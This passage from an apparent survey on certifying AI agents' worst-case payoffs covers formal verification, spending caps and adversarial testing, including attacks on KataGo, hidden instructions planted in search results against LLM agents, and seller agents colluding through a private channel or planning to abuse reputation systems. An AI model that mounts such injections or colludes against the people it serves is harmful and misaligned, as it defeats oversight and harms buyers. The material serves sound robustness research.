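In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues proposed a model in which the opponent can choose any of its actions, not just add noise. The model is a stochastic game between two agents with opposed interests in a continuous environment. Each agent uses a neural network to classify what it sees, then chooses its action by ordinary rules. Intended applications include autonomous driving and aircraft control.

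The classifier makes an infinite set of states manageable by dividing it into a finite number of regions. Suppose a buyer's network takes a demand index between 0 and 1 and outputs "calm" below 0.62 and "tight" above it. This splits the index into two intervals. If the payoffs and the next states also change only at a limited number of boundaries, the analyst can work with regions instead of single points and compute the value by repeated updates, as in Shapley's method for ordinary stochastic games. This certifies a worst-case payoff instead of a noise radius, but finding the regions can be slow because a ReLU network may have exponentially many of them.

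An analyst could apply the two-player method to a coalition by treating it as one opponent. In the later *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) allowed any number of agents, but they looked for equilibria that give the agents a high total payoff. Like other equilibria, these don't guarantee the buyer's payoff. They also found that exact backward induction can lead to arbitrarily bad equilibria.

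### Bounds over many steps

When an agent acts repeatedly, its verifier must feed the bounds from one step into the next, and small errors can grow quickly. Suppose an agent's memory holds two numbers, x and y, and each round replaces them with 0.7(x − y) and 0.7(x + y). This rotates the point (x, y) and shrinks its distance from zero by about 1%, so a small disturbance fades. Interval bounds ignore the relationship between x and y, so their width grows by a factor of 1.4 per round. For a disturbance of 0.01 in each number, the interval method gives a bound of 0.29 after ten rounds and 8.4 after twenty, although the true disturbance never exceeds about 0.014.

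*Zonotopes* reduce this problem by recording how each quantity depends on a shared list of disturbances. They represent the rotation exactly, but each ReLU or other nonlinear function adds a new error. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the effect in GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network that read text one token at a time. The experiments disturbed a single token and found the largest disturbance for which the answer could be proved unchanged using zonotopes.

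| Network | Certified radius 1,024 steps later, relative to one step (three training runs) |
|---|---|
| GRU | 0.000002, 0.00003 and 0.00004 |
| LSTM | 0.033, 0.013 and 0.121 |

The ratio had been predicted to stay above 0.1 for most documents. Recurrent networks usually depend less on a token the further back it lies, so the ratio's collapse probably reflects loose bounds more than real sensitivity. Each GRU bound also took 8.3 seconds at 1,024 steps, compared with 0.09 seconds at 16.

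With an *invariant*, the analyst doesn't have to follow the steps one by one. The analyst finds a set of states that contains the starting state and proves that a single step from anywhere in the set ends in the set, so the agent never leaves it. In the memory example, any circle around zero works. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark is of this kind. It combines a controller and the system it controls into one network and requires a proof over the whole range of states. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

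No method can decide every case in which the policy runs for an unlimited number of steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that a network four neurons wide, applied repeatedly to its own output, can carry out any computation. Deciding whether such a network ever reaches a bad state is therefore as hard as the halting problem, which no algorithm solves.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

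In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making such guarantees a general approach to AI safety. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

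The certificate for the purchasing game is a small example. The payoff table is the world model, "the expected payoff is at least 0.36" is the specification, and anyone who checks the four columns is the verifier. For an AI system in the open world, the model would have to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate the possible harm where it cannot be exact.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists *guaranteed safety by design* as a research area and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests turning part of what a network has learned into formally verified code. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models they can also analyse formally, by refining a predictive model and a simpler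 symbolic version of it together. It cites methods that measure the error between the two.

The main objection is that a proof can be valid even when the world model or the specification is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to harmful decisions. A hostile coalition makes this worse. If a model is right about 99.9% of situations but the sellers can bring about the other 0.1%, they can make the guarantee fail whenever they choose.

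The specification can fail even when the model is perfect. Suppose it requires the buyer to save at least 30% of the list price. The sellers can double the list price from $10 to $20 and offer a 40% discount. The buyer then pays $12, more than the original list price, and the certificate still holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate the first problem. They note that the world model need not be complete, because the specification determines how much detail it needs. A modest specification may need only a very simple model. This favours certifying a limit on what the agent can do and leaving the network itself unverified.

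### Certifying an outer limit instead

A spending cap is the simplest example. The agent sends each order to a small program, which approves it only if the total spent so far plus the new price is at most the cap. The total starts at zero and no approved order can push it over the cap, so by induction it never exceeds the cap. This holds for any network, any number of steps and any behaviour by the sellers.

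Suppose a firm needs 1,000 components a month and can always get them from a contract supplier for $10 each. It gives its agent $500 a month to look for better deals. In the worst case, hostile sellers take the $500 and deliver nothing, and the firm spends $10,500 instead of $10,000. If the firm also limits the agent to prices of $9 or less and payment on delivery, it loses nothing when sellers fail to deliver, and it saves at least $1 on each component that arrives and works. But the sellers can still refuse every order, so the guaranteed saving is zero.

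The operator can certify a positive payoff by letting the outer program make some of the decisions. In the purchasing game with two shops and a marketplace, the linear program's mixed strategy guarantees a payoff of 0.36. If the outer program fills 90% of the orders with that strategy and leaves 10% to the network, the average payoff is at least 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324 whatever the network does, because payoffs are never negative. If the network fills half of the orders, the guarantee falls to 0.18. The operator can therefore choose how much guaranteed payoff to give up for the network's possibly better decisions.

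The outer program needs its own proof, but it may be only a few dozen lines long. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies a similar idea at the boundary around a language model, where a certificate is accepted only if the proof checker Lean confirms it and a further audit passes.

The proof also depends on how the firm installs the program. If the agent has spent $400 of a $500 cap and the program checks two $80 orders at once, it may approve both and let the total reach $560. Every payment must go through the program, and the agent must not be able to change the program or open another account. Even then, the cap limits only what the agent pays. An agent can stay within its budget and still sign a five-year contract or tell a seller the highest price the firm would pay.

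## Searching for the worst case with trained adversaries

Most language-model agents are too large to verify, but anyone who can run an agent can attack it. The tester freezes the agent and trains opponents to lower its payoff. If they reduce a purchasing agent's average payoff to 0.30, its worst-case payoff is at most 0.30, and a vendor who guaranteed at least 0.36 was wrong. If they never get the average below 0.50, the guarantee is still unproven, because stronger opponents may exist.

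An attack on a frozen agent gives an upper bound on the payoff that agent's policy can guarantee, but not on what other policies can guarantee. In the purchasing game with two shops and a marketplace, a buyer that picks each option equally often guarantees only 0.2, while a better strategy guarantees 0.36.

### Freezing the agent and training its opponents

As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out, freezing one player turns a two-player game into an ordinary learning problem for the attacker. An attack by a coalition takes five steps:

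1. Freeze the agent's weights, prompt and tools, and start every episode with the same memory.
2. Reward the opponents for lowering the agent's payoff, not for their own profits.
3. Train them with several algorithms, starting points and budgets.
4. Pick the most damaging opponents and measure the agent's average payoff against them in fresh episodes.
5. Report the lowest payoff and the budget it took to find it.

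The fresh episodes matter because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low. Suppose 20 attackers each hold the agent to an expected payoff of exactly 0.5, and the tester plays 100 win-or-lose episodes against each. The lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.41.

Opponents that learn separately can get stuck, as can the methods that improve one opponent's strategy at a time. Suppose a buyer in the two-letter game orders on A with probability 0.6. The sellers do the most damage if both always avoid A, which leaves the buyer with 0.4. But if each starts by avoiding A less than 40% of the time and makes small improvements against the other, both end up always avoiding B, and the buyer gets 0.6. A tester can restart from many points, and can also let one controller choose both sellers' actions.

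The controller must not see more than the real sellers could share. In the game with leaked orders, sellers who cannot communicate hold a coin-tossing buyer to a payoff of 0.375, but a controller that sees both sellers' signals holds the buyer to 0.125. The lower figure would not refute a guarantee of 0.375 that assumes the sellers cannot communicate.

### Exploitability and approximate best responses

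The *exploitability* of a policy is the difference between the best payoff any policy could guarantee and the payoff this one guarantees. For the buyer that picks each option equally often, it is 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers usually average the difference over both seats. The values of the two seats cancel, so the result is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins from the policy.

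Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is impossible in a game like Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trains an *approximate best response* instead. This attacker searches ahead using a neural network and predicts the frozen agent's replies from the agent's own policy. The attacker can't win more than an exact best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

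In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare this bound with the exact exploitability. Against agents that had learned by a standard method, the attacker found 93% of the exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in liar's dice. They also tested the attacker against three simple policies in two-player no-limit poker with restricted bets. There they compared it with *local best response*, an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes that nobody bets again.

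| Frozen policy | Exploitability found by the trained attacker | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

A tester who ran only one of these methods would have missed about a third of one policy's exploitability. Other methods don't train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that searches for a varied set of game situations in which the agent fails.

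An attack may fail only because the attacker never began to learn. In chess, an attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues learned to beat an agent that had trained on 50,000 batches of games, but not one that had trained on 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never found a first way to win, so it had nothing to learn from.

Playing the agent against a strong opponent can greatly underestimate its worst-case loss. A nearly perfect Leduc poker program won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the same weak agent, because the program plays safely and doesn't look for its opponent's mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which beat those opponents but lose to others.

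Current practice still follows this pattern. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact exploitability in small poker games and trains a new attacker against each frozen policy in larger ones. Running the attack can take longer than training the agent. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training on a sequential game took under 4 hours and estimating exploitability took up to 12 hours.

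The result also depends on the attacker's ability, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the same attacker for every agent in a comparison. Even then, the ranking can change with the attacker. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two new agents for the seven-player board game were less exploitable than an older one when the attackers had few samples, but the order was no longer clear with the best attackers found.

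The usual definition of exploitability lets only one player deviate at a time, so it misses the main danger from a coalition, which is that its members deviate together. The two-letter equilibrium in which the buyer gets 1 has an exploitability of 0, although the sellers can cut the buyer's payoff to 0 by switching together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines *coalition exploitability* as the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating jointly. If each seller's payoff is 1 minus the buyer's, the coalition exploitability of this equilibrium is 1.

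Tests of agents in multiplayer games often leave out coalitions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate attacker for each seat against a frozen Liar's Poker agent, which shows how much one opponent can win but not how much two could win by cooperating.

### Attacks on robots and Go programs

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned four physical contests through at least 680 million time steps of self-play. Each attacker trained for only 20 million steps. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacking blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but fell into positions that made the runner's network choose bad moves. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

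Random and motionless blockers won less than 1% of the time, so testing against merely unusual opponents would not have revealed this weakness. More training against the attacker protected the runner from that attacker, but the same method then produced a new attacker that beat the runner.

Highly skilled agents can still be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Their first attacker, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead by tricking it into passing too early.

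The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and it won all 1,000 games against this attacker. So they trained another, starting it against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it had something to learn from. The new attacker, which amateurs can beat, lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and captures the group. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo was barred from passing early and played without search. Against KataGo without that restriction, it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

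KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests this defence and two others. The table combines its results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Against the earlier attacker | Against a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Lost none of 1,000 games | Lost 95.7%, examining 4,096 positions per move |
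| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Lost none of 50 games | Lost 47%, examining 4,096 positions |
| Longer training on ring positions | Never lost | Lost 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent | Lost 81%, examining 512 positions |

The attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. More search helped that program, but another attacker still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat it too.

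Go should be an easy case for a defender because the rules are exact, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs are far better than any human. A buyer that reads free-form messages from several sellers gives its attackers many more options. These experiments are between two and seven years old and used one attacker at a time.

### Attacks on language-model agents

The largest recent effort also uses a single attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to hide instructions in material another agent reads, such as a search result. The model found more successful attacks than human testers did, and its total rose when it had more attempts. In a related test, attackers that could revise an attack after seeing the target's response did better than attackers with the same number of separate tries. Wallace and colleagues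 used the model to train GPT-5.6 but still describe robustness as "far from solved". They add that models easily overfit to a fixed collection of attacks, as KataGo did.

In negotiation, a small trained attacker can exploit a much larger model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. The two models had to divide coins. Each was privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the coins were worth more to the one with the winning hand. After about 50 training steps, the attacker began to gain at the larger model's expense. It sometimes claimed that it deserved the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this when running with little reasoning.

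The same attack failed against an agent that Piche and colleagues had trained to reward cooperation and punish greed. The attacker learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more. But that attacker was maximising its own reward, and a hostile one would disregard the lost reward. Against greedy agents from separate training runs, the cooperative agent earned 26.2 per round, compared with 41.6 against copies of itself. Its worst-case payoff is therefore at most 26.2 per round, although Piche and colleagues reasonably call it robust to exploitation. They also say that their tests give no worst-case guarantee.

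Attackers that only follow a prompt are weaker tests than trained attackers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that language models can work out what the other side wants but do not reliably use this to get a better deal. With training, however, a 30-billion-parameter model in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. A buyer that does well against prompted sellers may therefore do much worse against trained ones.

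Market simulations have more sellers, but they mostly act separately. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), buying agents favoured the first proposal so strongly that responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. An untrained hostile seller could exploit this by answering first. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested whether sellers would plan to abuse a reputation system without being told to. It detected such plans in 43% of checks for one weakness, the period before buyers have any feedback. *BazaarBench* (2026) adds explicit adversarial instructions in some of its 45 runs with five models.

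Two studies examine coalitions of language-model agents. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, two of the four players in a bluffing game could use a private channel. With the channel, they challenged other players' claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In a second game, where players share a river and an orchard, the other two players almost stopped scoring. Equality between the players' scores, measured on a scale where 1 means equal, fell from 0.94 to 0.67 with the channel and to 0.79 when the pair received only a shared hint. *Colosseum* comes closer to testing a hostile coalition, because one of its prompts instructs secret partners to steer the other agents into conflicting choices and lower their joint reward.

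Outside language models, *Learning to Contest* (2026) did train a coalition. It froze a policy for sharing resources among six agents and trained up to four defectors, all using one policy, to take more than their share. A lone defector gained the most, since several defectors left less for one another to take. This result doesn't carry over to a coalition that cares only about harming the agent. Adding a member can't weaken such a coalition, because the new member can always act as it would have outside the coalition.

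| Study | Attackers | Coordination | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | One | None | Trained to make the target fail |
| Piche and colleagues | One | None | Trained for its own reward |
| *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* | Several sellers | Separate | Prompted |
| *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* | Two | Private channel or shared hint | Prompted |
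| *Colosseum* | Several | Secret joint planning | Prompted |
| *Learning to Contest* | Up to four | One shared policy | Trained for their own gain |

None of these studies trained several language-model agents together to minimise another agent's payoff. An operator who wants to test a guarantee against a coalition would have to build that attack.

### What sampled opponents can guarantee

Sampling can prove a lower bound, but only on the average payoff against a known source of opponents. Suppose an operator draws opponents at random from a pool and plays n independent episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% confidence, the agent's true mean payoff against that pool is at least

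observed average − √(ln(100) / (2n)).

For a margin of 0.05, n must be at least ln(100)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 921.03, so 922 episodes are enough. If the agent averages 0.62 over 922 episodes, the operator can certify an expected payoff of at least 0.57 against opponents from this pool.

The buyer's mean payoff can be high even when a few opponents are very bad for it. If one pair of sellers in a hundred holds the buyer to 0, the mean falls by at most 0.01. The operator needs 1,843 episodes per pair to bound the payoff against each of 100 known pairs separately, with 99% confidence that all the bounds hold. The lowest bound also holds for any random mixture of the 100 pairs. The episodes must be independent, so neither the buyer nor the sellers can carry memories from one to the next.

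Some bounds extend to opponents the agent has not met, provided they come from the same distribution as the opponents it trained with. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) trained a robot with 10 to 40 simulated partners and derived a bound on its performance with new ones. The bound held in a test with 1,000 new partners, all drawn from the training distribution.

A test against sellers drawn from a fixed distribution gives no guarantee against sellers who adapt. In the purchasing game, a buyer that always orders on the marketplace averages about 0.45 when the sellers toss fair coins, so a test of 922 orders supports a guarantee of about 0.40 against those sellers. If both sellers adapt by stocking only their own shops, the buyer earns nothing.

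The same thing happened to KataGo. After the ban on early passing, it won 1,000 straight games against the first attacker, enough to conclude with 99% confidence that it would lose to that attacker less than 0.5% of the time. This bound probably still holds, but it doesn't apply to the second attacker, which won every game when KataGo played without search. Opponents may not need a copy of the agent to adapt. A Go expert on the team of Wang and colleagues learned the ring attack by studying game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

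Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no statistical test, however many episodes it uses, can rule out a later attack if the attacker behaves normally until the agent is certified and nobody monitors the agent afterwards.

### Reading the gap between a certificate and an attack

A policy's true worst-case payoff lies between its certified lower bound and its payoff under the best attack found. For example, the purchasing agent that leaves half of its orders to a neural network has a certified payoff of 0.18. If the best attack found reduces its payoff to 0.27, the true worst case is between 0.18 and 0.27, and only 0.18 belongs in the certificate.

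A gap can come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both. The bound here is probably loose, because it assumes that the network earns nothing on its half of the orders. A verifier might raise the bound by proving something about the network. If the best attack had only lowered the payoff to 0.41, the tester would know that the attack was weak, since no policy in this game guarantees more than 0.36.

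When the value of the game is unknown, the tester can first measure the attack's strength on a smaller game whose value is known. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a player's winnings as a fraction of the exact best-response payoff, and the same measure works for attackers. If an attack achieves only 70% of the possible damage in the small game, the tester has little reason to trust it in the large one. A score of 99% is encouraging but doesn't prove that the attack will do as well in the large game.

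The tester should also plot the lowest payoff against the attack budget. If the payoff is still falling at the end of the budget, a larger budget would probably lower it further. A flat curve is only limited evidence that the tester has found the worst case. After early passing was banned, the first attacker trained against KataGo won no games, but a second attack succeeded using about 100 times as much computing power as the first.

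Sometimes the buyer's payoff under attack falls below the certified bound. Suppose the bound is 0.36, but the buyer averages 0.30 over 922 fresh episodes against one fixed attack. With 99% confidence, the buyer's true mean against that attack is below 0.35, so something in the certificate is wrong. The payoff table may be too optimistic, the sellers may have an action the analyst left out, or the software may not play the certified strategy. The tester should therefore attack the deployed system as well as the analyst's model of it, because an attack inside the model cannot expose errors in the payoff table or find a missing action.
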